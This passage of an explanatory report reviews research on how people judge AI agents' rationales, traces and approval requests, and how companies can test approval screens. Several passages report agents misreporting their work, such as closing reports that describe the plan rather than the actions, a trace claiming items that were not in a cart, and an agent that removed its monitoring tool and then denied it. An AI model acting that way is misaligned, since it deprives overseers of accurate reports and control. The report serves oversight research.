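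They measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than from differences between raters or chance. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.40 is poor and 0.60 or more is good.

| Raters per report | Reliability of the average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
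| 15 | 0.90 |

A single reviewer's score is therefore weak evidence of a report's quality. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters, and dropping the standard on visuals would raise the reliability of three raters to 0.76. Experienced reviewers might agree more often than these novices, though real reports would be harder to score than the short, self-contained problems used here. Most of the raters said they were somewhat or fairly confident in their assessments, despite disagreeing so much.

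Averaging several scores makes the result more stable but doesn't show that the scores measure good reasoning. The raters complained that the guide rewarded headings and neatly separated information even when the content was weak. One said that a report could score highly without answering the question. The "accuracy" score depended on whether a judgment was clear and unconditional, not whether it was true, and it had little relation to the other scores. Rewarding format is a serious weakness when the writer is a language model, which can produce every expected heading in seconds.

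Reviewers can also disagree about published work. The CIA (2026) announced in February that its director had ordered 19 intelligence products retracted or substantially revised for failing tradecraft standards and lacking political independence. An outside advisory board had identified the products. The agency's own reviewers had probably approved them, in which case the two groups reached opposite conclusions about the same texts.

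### Whether structured reasoning improves the writer's judgment

The standards could help analysts, who may think more carefully when they have to write down assumptions and alternatives, or readers, who can use what the analysts wrote. Most of the research is about analysts.

Intelligence agencies have focused on structured analytic techniques, step-by-step methods meant to reduce bias. Mandel and Tetlock read Directive 203's demand for methods that "reveal and mitigate bias" as a reference to these techniques. They argue that agencies adopted them because prominent insiders found them sensible, without testing whether they worked. In 2010, Richards Heuer, who devised one of the best-known techniques, questioned whether it needed an experiment and said he was inclined to rely on common sense.

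Heuer's technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, uses a matrix with the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows. The analyst rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

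The rule can give strange results. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence, rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for hypothesis A and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for hypothesis B. The rule ranks B first because its negative ratings total −1 and A's total −2, although four of the five pieces strongly favour A.

The experiment tested the analysis of competing hypotheses with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them were trained in the technique and had to use it. The other half could use any method and received the training afterwards. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work, so that paper describes the same experiment.

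The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. If the characteristics are treated as independent, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives a 46% chance that he was a Conda, 31% a Dengo, 15% a Bango and 8% an Acanda.

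| | Used the technique | Free choice of method |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Took population shares into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Final conclusion matched own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The technique did not help analysts choose the right tribe, and their probabilities were slightly worse, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). It did make them better at judging which clues were useful. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But among analysts who used the technique, those who rated the clues better did not give noticeably more accurate probabilities.

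The sample is too small to rule out a benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in choosing the right tribe runs from about 24 points worse with the technique to 29 points better. The analysts also didn't follow the technique closely. Only five of the 25 relied solely on the evidence against each hypothesis, as they had been taught. Most weighed evidence on both sides, which was arguably wiser.

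The task also put the technique at an unusual disadvantage, because the technique has no step for base rates, which here were the tribes' shares of the population. Based on the published figures, a person who weighed all 12 clues perfectly but ignored those shares would have given the Acanda tribe a 36% chance and ranked it first, although it was actually the least likely of the four. This omission would do no harm on a problem where the hypotheses start out equally likely.

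The researchers tested whether Heuer's procedure adds anything to a plain request to consider alternatives, and they found no sign that it does. The experiment isn't evidence against considering alternatives in general, because the untrained group was also told to consider the likelihood of every hypothesis and explain why they rejected the others. All 25 people in that group identified all four tribes, and 16 drew a matrix without being asked.

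Mandel and colleagues got better results by correcting the probabilities afterwards. They replaced each analyst's four numbers with the nearest set that added up to 100%, so that 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected numbers of all 50 analysts brought it down to 9, a total reduction of 61%.

Simple alternatives would have done almost as well. Giving every tribe a 25% chance produces an average error of 13.5 points, which is lower than the error in a typical analyst's corrected judgments. Using the population shares as the probabilities produces an error of 9.5 points, almost as low as that of all 50 analysts together. This suggests that an AI's rationale should show how often similar requests have turned out to be right before arguing about the details of this one. If the AI gives probabilities for several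 options, software should also check that they add up to 100%.

Mandel and Tetlock also object that when agencies teach analysts to avoid bias, they warn against overconfidence but hardly mention underconfidence, which some studies have found in intelligence forecasts. A one-sided warning may make analysts hedge more without improving their judgment. Telling an AI to "express appropriate uncertainty" could have the same effect.

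The content of a rationale may indicate the writer's skill. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, used computational text analysis to look for distinctive reasoning strategies in forecasters' written reasons. But a habit that good forecasters share may not cause their accuracy, and a language model can imitate the habit without having the skill. Instructing an AI to write like an expert may therefore not improve its recommendations.

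### Judging the reasoning or the result

Directive 203 mainly holds analysts accountable for their process, or how they reasoned and wrote. An organisation can instead judge them by outcomes, or how often they were right. Earlier research had warned that focusing on outcomes tends to make judgment worse. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They found that accountability for outcomes had long-term benefits in uncertain, changing conditions.

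Accountability is not a reliable remedy, however. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) note in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that it improves calibration under some conditions. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation Tetlock supervised, found no general improvement on highly unpredictable or politically charged tasks, and sometimes a decline.

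An AI system does not feel accountable, but its owner has to decide what to reward when choosing between models or prompts. Scoring only the written rationale favours the system that has best learned the format. Checking each system's stated likelihoods against results is harder to game. Of the requests that an agent labels "likely" to be right, between 55% and 80% should turn out to be right.

### What the reader gains

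None of these experiments gave decision-makers finished reports and measured whether their decisions improved. The little evidence about readers mainly concerns how they interpret particular phrases and ratings. Kent's colleagues showed how differently experts can understand the same words, which supports printing the percentages beside the terms.

Ratings can confuse readers too. Intelligence services often grade a source's reliability from A to F and the credibility of its information from 1 to 6. Mandel and Tetlock cite a study in which analysts used both grades to estimate the chance that the information was accurate. Their estimates were inconsistent when the two grades differed, and the analysts agreed with each other much less as the gap widened. Ratings of likelihood and confidence can also differ, so putting them in separate sentences may not be enough to make them clear.

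An organisation that wants evidence about decisions has to look outside intelligence, to experiments on sources, stated uncertainty and counterarguments with members of the public and students. Like most operators of AI systems, these participants were not professional readers of intelligence.

### Rewriting an agent's rationale

Suppose the office manager's agent displays this text above the Approve button:

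> I recommend sending the third-quarter forecast to the accountant, who asked for it on Tuesday. I carefully reviewed the relevant files and identified the latest version. I also checked the address against earlier correspondence, so I am highly confident that the forecast will reach the right person. Sending it now will keep the year-end accounts on schedule and avoid unnecessary follow-up. I found no issues that would prevent sending it today, and everything appears to be in order.

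Every sentence in the rationale could be true, but the manager has little to check. Applying the sources standard means naming the email and the file instead of writing "the relevant files". The agent had assumed that the latest file was the right one, but the shared drive holds two candidates. Somebody saved version 4 on Monday, while version 3 is older but has the finance director's approval.

That is an assumption, and the assumptions standard requires the agent to state it. The agent also assumed that the shared drive holds every version, although it can't see files on people's laptops. Under the alternatives standard, the agent has to present version 3 as a real option. The argument standard requires it to mention the missing approval near the top, because that is the strongest point against the proposal. Under the consistency standard, the agent would also note that the manager sent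 the approved version last quarter.

The agent has to replace "highly confident" with a likelihood and state its basis separately. In the software's records, the newest file was the right one in 14 of 20 similar cases, or 70%, which falls in the "likely" range. For relevance, the agent can drop the claim about the accounts schedule, which applies to either version. The risk of sending outdated figures is more useful. A chart is unnecessary because there are only two files to compare. The accuracy standard requires the agent to recommend a specific version, so that someone can later record whether it was right.

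The rewritten rationale might read:

- Proposal: Send version 4 of the third-quarter forecast to the accountant. It does not have the finance director's approval.
- Sources: The accountant's email (Tuesday, 14:05) asks for "the current forecast". Version 4 (Monday, 16:10) is the newest file on the shared drive.
- Assumption: Nobody has a newer file elsewhere. If somebody does, the accountant will get outdated figures.
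- Alternative: Send version 3, which has approval. You sent the approved version last quarter.
- Likelihood: Version 4 is likely (55–80%) to be the right one. The newest file was right in 14 of 20 similar cases.
- Confidence: Low, because only three of those cases involved an unapproved file.
- What would change this: A newer file, or a rule that only approved forecasts may leave the company.

This is much easier to check, but it is 50% longer than the original, and a manager with forty requests waiting won't read it every time. The standards may be more useful as a checklist for finding the one line to show on screen. Here that line would be "Version 4 is newer, but only version 3 has the finance director's approval." The manager can probably settle that in seconds, and can click a button to see the rest.

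The surrounding software should supply the links, dates, approval status and past results. Only the model can report what it assumed and which options it weighed, though it could name version 3 without having considered it. Naming it would still help the manager, but asking the model for alternatives before it chooses might also improve its choice.

Experiments support some of these changes, while others rest on professional practice.

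| Change | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Link to the exact email and file | Experiment: Kim and colleagues found better decisions with sources beside a bare answer |
| One line with the deciding fact | Experiment: a short reason helped people catch wrong proposals in Wright and colleagues' first convoy study |
| Likelihood taken from past results | Partial: Steyvers and colleagues found better calibration, but no better final answers, when wording matched the model's probability |
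| A real alternative | Mixed: explanations of every option helped in Cohen and colleagues' logic task, but ranked diagnoses did not stop radiologists from following wrong advice |
| Stated assumptions | Mostly practice: Ghosh and colleagues found no clear gain from asking reviewers to identify assumptions |
| Percentages beside likelihood terms | Practice, and Kent's informal survey |
| Separate confidence level | Practice |
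| Comparison with earlier decisions | Practice |
| What would change the judgment | Practice |

Among the changes based on practice, the separate confidence level is the hardest to justify on an approval screen. Analysts are trained to separate how likely something is from how confident they are in that estimate, but most office managers have never come across a phrase like "likely, with low confidence." The reason for the rating, that only three earlier cases involved an unapproved file, is clearer without the label.

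## Approving an agent's actions and checking its finished work

Deciding whether to send the forecast involves only one file and one recipient. The office manager could also go to a meeting and leave the agent with a bigger job, such as collecting the quarter's invoices, checking them against the bank statement and sending the totals to the accountant. The agent may open dozens of files before it asks for approval, or it may finish without asking.

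### How judging an agent differs from judging an answer

An agent's result depends on many steps. The coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed contained about 61 recorded actions on average. If every action had a 99% chance of being right and nobody corrected a mistake, a job of 61 steps would go entirely right only 54% of the time. Agents can notice and fix their own mistakes, so real jobs may go better. The manager can't judge the last step without knowing what came before it. Emailing the accountant a spreadsheet of totals is harmless, but it becomes a serious problem if an earlier step copied everyone's salary into the file.

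The agent also has to make choices that the manager never mentioned, such as which quarter an invoice issued in September and paid in October belongs to. Longer instructions can help, but in interviews for *Atlas* (2026), researchers who use coding agents almost daily reported that even written plans did not fully specify the choices the agents made.

A manager can ignore a bad answer, but some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that the accountant has already read. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of developer documentation, warns that an action may already be complete when the company's monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not reverse it. Irreversible actions are rare, at least in programming. Of the 355,942 actions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, only 0.3% matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder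 and everything in it. Asking for approval before each of those would have interrupted at most one session in five.

The operator has often also stopped watching. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company. Eleven switched to other work while the agent ran, and seven mentioned their phone or social media. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but most found its trace hard to follow. One person who couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing said, "I basically trust it".

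### Hidden mistakes in finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check work that looks complete. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent on six small programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a mistake that an automatic check caught in two, and had a mistake that the check missed in the other two. The instructions had warned that the check covered only basic functionality.

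People readily spotted the mistakes that made the check fail, but they fixed the hidden ones in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the mistake, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high after a miss as after a successful repair (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round).

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and those ratings were more informative. The average was 4.14 when participants had fixed the hidden mistake and 3.49 when they had missed it. Hindsight may explain part of the gap, because someone who has just found a mistake will feel thorough. Still, an employer would probably learn more by asking operators what they checked than by asking how sure they are.

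A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Skill at the task mattered more than practice with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes and beginners 17%, while frequent users of agents did no better than occasional ones.

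The tasks were small, and a careful programmer could have tested each one in minutes. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic assignment in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists think aloud while an agent helped them with a data-science exercise that a large American company had used in hiring. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave.

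The written brief stated that the data didn't record who had left. With no further guidance, the agent would invent a stand-in for leaving, calculate it from facts such as working patterns, and then use the same facts to predict it. The model was in effect predicting its own inputs, so its reported accuracy of 90% or more was meaningless. Fifteen people submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw.

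People who delegated more to the agent finished more of the exercise but were also more likely to submit something invalid. The experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, but finished less. Trust was associated with feeling confident and satisfied, but not with better work. With only 20 people, these findings are tentative and need follow-up, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The flaw is still instructive because the finished notebook looked professional and the mistake was hidden in its best number.

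### When a reasonable process leads to a wrong result

When an agent's result looks fine, the obvious way to help an operator check it is to show how the agent got there. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft that tested this, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. Its trace lists the plan, every action with a short explanation, and screenshots taken along the way.

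The first study had people run several errands at once. One errand was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated one. Only three of those six people noticed the estimate, and none of the three found the right answer. In another errand, according to the trace, the agent had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two.

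People complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays in the second study: a flowchart of the main steps, a paragraph describing the result with links to screenshots, and a "specification" listing the requirements the result had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. People caught 39% of wrong results with the flowchart, 52% with the linked paragraph and 65% with the specification. Each display came with its own tasks, only two of which had wrong results, so these differences could easily be due to the tasks rather than the displays.

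Half of the participants explained accepting at least one wrong result by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A sensible plan is some evidence of a good result, and people also caught errors by noticing that the plan had left something out. But an agent can carry out a sensible plan incorrectly. For example, "Open the aquarium's website and read the prices" is a sensible step, but a flowchart box with those words looks the same whether the agent read the child's price or made it up.

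For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a link to the relevant step. Twelve new people each judged eight finished results, four with the original trace and four with the redesign. Half of the results were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

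| | Original trace | Redesigned trace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right result (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

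Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that the redesign had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The four-point gain came entirely from two fewer rejections of correct results, and people caught no additional mistakes.

The redesign did change how confident people were when they missed mistakes. With the original trace, they were about 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a right one. An employer could have used that difference to decide which results to recheck. With the redesign, the gap disappeared, and people were if anything slightly more confident in the wrong results.

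These results come from very few judgments. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from a loss of about half a standard deviation to a gain of almost one. The time saving was 0.65 standard deviations, with an interval from 1.54 faster to 0.12 slower, so it may not be real. Misplaced confidence rose by 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, so the effect could be almost nothing or very large. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

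The researchers suspect that the green ticks were misleading. They had written the lists by hand from the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly reported that a requirement was met, the screen showed a tick beside it. Changing the layout would not fix this, because the error is in the trace.

### The agent's account and the software's record

Operators can check an agent's claims against its action log, but they usually read its closing report instead, which leaves out most of what the agent did. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the reports and asked it to reconstruct the agents' actions, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log. The reports were no more complete in sessions that went well than in sessions a person later had to correct, so a thorough-sounding report is not a sign of good work.

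As an agent departed from its original plan, its reports also tended to describe the plan rather than what it had done. An agent that planned to match every invoice with a payment but gave up halfway may still report as though it had followed the plan, and the manager most needs an accurate report in those cases. Agents can also give false reports about the safeguards themselves. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that one agent had removed a monitoring tool and then told the user it had not.

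Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried having a second model compare the report with the log, and it was too lenient. They hand-checked 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle. The log did not support 63 of them, and the model had accepted 37 of those 63. A "checked by AI" label beside an agent's report would therefore be weak reassurance, although the sample consists of difficult claims and so doesn't show how often reports are wrong in general.

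Few people keep the record that would settle such questions. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited their agents' actions. A log also lists everything in chronological order, so the manager has to work out which of sixty entries are relevant to the current request.

### Approving an action with its history in view

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a screen that does some of that work for the operator. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient, the agent may send email, and the file name is unremarkable. But the agent built the file several steps earlier from raw invoice rows, which the user had said must not go out, and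 nothing in the request shows this.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests to approve or deny. Half of the requests would have broken the user's rule. Four groups of 20 saw different screens, each with more help than the one before:

- a short description of the action
- the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient
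- those details, the user's original instruction and a full log in order of time
- the same facts, arranged around a consequence statement, which is one sentence on what the action would do in light of the earlier steps

For report.csv, the reviewer saw a consequence statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving would send it to the auditor. The statement did not label this a violation, so the reviewer had to compare it with the instruction, which appeared word for word at the top of the screen. The reviewer could also open the logged events behind the statement. The software took all of its evidence from recorded events and never used the agent's own account of what it had done.

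The d′ and c figures in the table come from applying the earlier formulas to the published counts.

| | Short description | Exact details | Instruction and log | Consequence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate actions approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| d′ | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| c | −0.75 | −0.56 | −0.35 | −0.19 |
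| Questions about the action answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16 seconds | 23 seconds | 39 seconds | 33 seconds |

With each addition, people became stricter, approving fewer unsafe actions and fewer legitimate ones. They also seem to have become better at telling the two apart. If they had only become stricter, unsafe approvals would have fallen to about 43% when legitimate approvals fell to 85.8%, but they fell to 24.2%.

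The result is encouraging but less certain than the steady improvement across screens suggests. From the barest screen to the fullest, d′ rose by 0.52, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 1.06 even if every decision counts as independent. The benefit of the last step, from the log to the consequence statement, is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the statement cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement saved about five seconds per decision and may have helped people understand the request. Hossain and colleagues also describe people's confidence as better calibrated with the statement, because the Brier score improved from 0.164 to 0.143, but the higher accuracy alone would produce an improvement of about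 that size.

The cause of the earlier gain is also unclear, because the third screen added the log and the user's instruction together. Part of the benefit may have come from rereading the instruction, which would add one line to any approval screen.

For the manager with 900 right requests and 100 wrong ones, replacing the short description with the consequence statement would lead to about 31 fewer wrong approvals, about 53 more needless refusals and nearly five extra hours of reading a year. That would be worthwhile for requests that could expose salaries, but not for requests to rename a file. The figures may also overstate how well the screen would work, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and people who meet one unsafe request in ten, or in a thousand, will probably read less carefully.

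The statement worked no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several intermediate files. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each. One sentence may be too short to explain that the salaries went from the payroll sheet to a draft, then to a summary and then to the attachment.

The statements in the experiment were also correct, but a real system has to work them out and could get some wrong. In a separate test, the software that tracks where each file came from identified 107 of 120 forbidden actions and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 permitted ones. It did considerably worse when part of the record was missing. Participants in the experiment never had to spot a wrong statement, and a confidently worded error could mislead people much as the green ticks may have done.

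The tracking software was more effective at blocking actions than at helping the reader. When it blocked everything it flagged or could not trace, forbidden actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 test runs with one agent, and completed legitimate jobs fell from 104 to 100 in another 120. Where a company can write a rule precisely enough for software to enforce, it should do that first and keep the approval screen for cases that need judgment.

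### Showing the choices nobody asked for

A log doesn't show operators the options an agent never tried. In the aquarium task, Washington residents pay a different price, but the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Its answer could therefore be wrong for this family even if the calculation was correct, and only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, tested whether showing people the paths an agent did not take helps them. The 48 participants, who knew some statistics, each gave estimates on two questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have affairs. They gave one estimate before seeing an AI's analysis and another afterward. For one question they saw a single analysis. For the other they saw three or nine, each based on different but defensible choices about the data, and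 some of these analyses pointed in opposite directions.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result:

weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The weight of advice is 0.6 if the manager guesses that unpaid invoices come to $10,000, the agent reports $20,000 and the manager settles on $16,000, which is 60% of the way to the agent's figure. In the experiment, seeing several analyses lowered the weight of advice by about 0.28 (interval 0.15 to 0.41). People also spent about 138 seconds longer on the display and found it harder work. Nine analyses had no clear advantage over three.

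That is a large effect, but the comparison favoured it. The single analysis was always the lowest or highest of the nine, and an ordinary one would mislead people less. The alternatives also came from expert analysts, whereas an agent asked to list its own may leave out the one that matters. And because the questions had no agreed answer, moving away from the extremes does not prove that people's judgment improved.

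Two of the findings matter for an approval screen. When the researchers asked what they would try next, participants rarely came up with a different analysis, so a "consider alternatives" button is unlikely to do much. Seeing several conflicting results changed what participants believed more than how sure they were of it, and hardly widened the range of answers they thought plausible.

Pu and colleagues built a side panel that reads an agent's trace while it works and lists decisions the user never specified, along with suggestions. Sixteen people used an agent to make short videos or small web applications, once with the panel and once without. They spent 13% of the waiting time on other browser tabs with the panel and 35% without it. Six people discovered an unwanted decision before the agent had finished, when little would be lost by stopping it.

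The median rating for mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5 out of 7 with the panel, and some people felt it made them think about small and large matters at once. One designer wanted to know where the agent had got the font, but the panel showed her questions about an algorithm that she had been happy to leave to the agent. Pu and colleagues did not measure whether the finished videos and applications were any better. The panel also depended partly on what the agent wrote about its own work, so it could miss a choice that the agent never mentioned.

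A useful explanation for the manager is probably one line that states the agent's choice and how it affects the result: "I counted invoices by issue date. Counting by payment date would lower the total by $3,100." The manager knows which date the accountant uses and can judge whether the difference is worth a reply.

### A checklist for an approval screen

Nobody has tested all of these features together. The ones about instructions, exact details and recorded history have the most direct support, which comes from Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Several of the others are sensible practice.

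1. Ask only when it matters. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions run, asking about risky ones and never allowing some at all. Anything that leaves the company or can't be undone belongs in the group that needs approval.
2. Put the operator's own instruction at the top, word for word. The manager may have written "totals only" two hours and one meeting ago.
3. Show the exact file, recipient and amount, taken from the software that will carry out the action. If any of them changes after approval, ask again.
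4. State the consequence in one sentence that takes the earlier steps into account, such as "This file includes figures from the payroll sheet." For a long chain of files, show the chain.
5. Link the sentence to the logged events behind it. If part of the record is missing, say which part, and don't let the gap look like a clean result.
6. Name the one or two unrequested choices that change the result most, and give the result under the alternative.
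7. Say whether the action can be undone, and how. Where possible, have the software save a copy first, so that the operator doesn't have to catch every mistake in advance.
8. Label the agent's summary as the agent's own account and place it below the record. Use a green tick only for something the software has tested.
9. Offer more than yes and no. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, recommends separating the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. The manager might accept email in general but not this attachment.
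10. Don't treat a run of approvals as permission to stop asking. The same work warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and an operator who has pressed Approve forty times in a row may simply want to go home.

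## Testing a reasoning display before and after it goes into use

A company could follow that checklist closely and still end up with a display that doesn't help, because the checklist is based on experiments with other people, tasks and mistakes. To find out whether the display helps, the company needs to test it with its own staff before launch. It also has to keep measuring afterward, which is harder because an agent good enough to use makes few mistakes for operators to catch.

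### Setting up the trial

The participants should be people who will use the display, working on cases from their own job. Students and online volunteers are easier to recruit, but they lack knowledge that operators have from the job, such as that an accountant has left the firm. Past requests with known outcomes are the simplest test cases. The queue should be about as long as a normal one, since someone with 12 requests and plenty of time will read more carefully than someone rushing through 40.

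A test of a reasoning display should compare operators who see the AI's advice and reasons with operators who see the same advice alone, rather than with operators who have no AI. All of them see the same request, file and recipient, and random assignment decides who also sees the reasons. The advice should come from one model and stay fixed, unlike in Fernandes and colleagues' comparison of full traces with summaries.

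The trial also needs several examples of each kind of mistake the agent really makes. Mistakes written by hand may be clumsier or cleverer than the agent's own, so it is better to produce them by withholding information from the agent. For example, if the experimenters remove the newest forecast from the folder before the agent looks, it will recommend the old one and write its usual reasons.

For every decision, the software should record whether the operator approved the request, how long they took, which links they opened and how sure they felt. When an operator rejects a request, it should also record what they did instead, because they may have replaced one mistake with another.

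### Deciding how much harm to tolerate

Before anyone sees a result, the company should write down how many extra wrong approvals it would accept in return for fewer needless refusals. Take the manager who receives 900 right requests and 100 wrong ones a year, and suppose that the rationale raises approval of the right ones by 5 percentage points. That saves 45 needless refusals. If a wrong approval does *k* times as much harm as a needless refusal, the benefit disappears when wrong approvals rise by

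tolerable rise = 45 ÷ k

The company can tolerate nine more wrong approvals, or 9 points, if *k* is 5, but only about 2 points if *k* is 20.

The display passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rise in wrong approvals lies below that limit. "No significant increase" is a much weaker result, because a small trial will produce it almost regardless of the display's effect on wrong approvals.

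### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that operators approve 54% of wrong requests without the rationale, about the rate in Palod and colleagues' answer-only group, and the company wants to detect a fall to 44%. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the fall is real, four trials in five will find it statistically significant. Only decisions about wrong advice count here:

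decisions per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.54 × 0.46 + 0.44 × 0.56) ÷ (0.54 − 0.44)² ≈ 390

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no decisions vary by chance.

This would be enough if 390 different people made one decision each. But a person who approves one wrong request is more likely than average to approve the next, so four decisions by one person contain less information than four by different people. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the total has to grow:

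inflation = 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3

people per condition = 390 × 1.3 ÷ 4 ≈ 127

So the trial needs roughly 125 people per condition, or 250 altogether. The assumed correlation is a guess and could well be higher. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.2 for a related behaviour, how often users questioned an AI's answers within the same conversation. At 0.2, the trial would need 156 people per condition.

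Many of the experiments on reasoning displays were far smaller. The table uses the same assumptions, including four wrong-advice decisions per person.

| People per condition | Margin of error for the difference | Chance of detecting a 10-point fall | Fall it would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±23 points | 14% | 30 points |
| 25 | ±16 points | 24% | 22 points |
| 50 | ±11 points | 42% | 16 points |
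| 127 | ±7 points | 80% | 10 points |

Palod and colleagues' experiment matches the second row, with 25 people per display and four wrong answers each. A study of that size will miss a useful improvement three times out of four. A difference must be about 16 points or more to be significant, so any significant result will exaggerate a true effect of 10 points by more than half. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people use both versions of an agent's trace, which removes some of the differences between people, but with 24 wrong results per version the margin of error is still about 27 points either way. Small studies can reveal problems that affect everyone, such as a button nobody can find or a sentence everyone misreads, but they can seldom show which of two sensible displays helps people catch more mistakes.

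A company without 250 operators can test each one on more wrong requests. With ten per person, 74 people per condition would be enough, and with twenty, 57. The number never falls below 39, because extra decisions by the same people eventually add almost no information. Having everyone use both displays, in random order and on different cases, would cut the total from about 250 people to about 90. But someone who has learned from the rationale which fact to look up may keep looking it up after the rationale is removed.

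Showing that a display is harmless can take more people than showing that it helps. If the rationale makes no difference to wrong approvals, a company with a 9-point limit would need about 155 people per condition to show that the display meets it. A company with a limit of 2.25 points, the exact figure when *k* is 20, would need about 2,500. When mistakes are that serious, a trial will hardly ever show that a display is harmless, so the company should insist on a display that clearly reduces wrong approvals or have software block the dangerous actions.

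### Grouping decisions by person and by case

The analysis has to allow for differences between cases as well as people. Suppose the trial contains only four wrong requests, and the rationale's effect varies between requests with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even with unlimited participants, the average effect would have a margin of error of about 10 points, because those four requests might be unusually easy or hard to explain. With 20 wrong requests the margin falls to about 4 points, so it makes sense to prepare 20 and give each person a different four.

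The usual tool is a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the display's effect while accounting for differences in how readily people approve and how deceptive the cases are. The regression should also let the display's effect vary from case to case.

### Why rare mistakes are harder to catch

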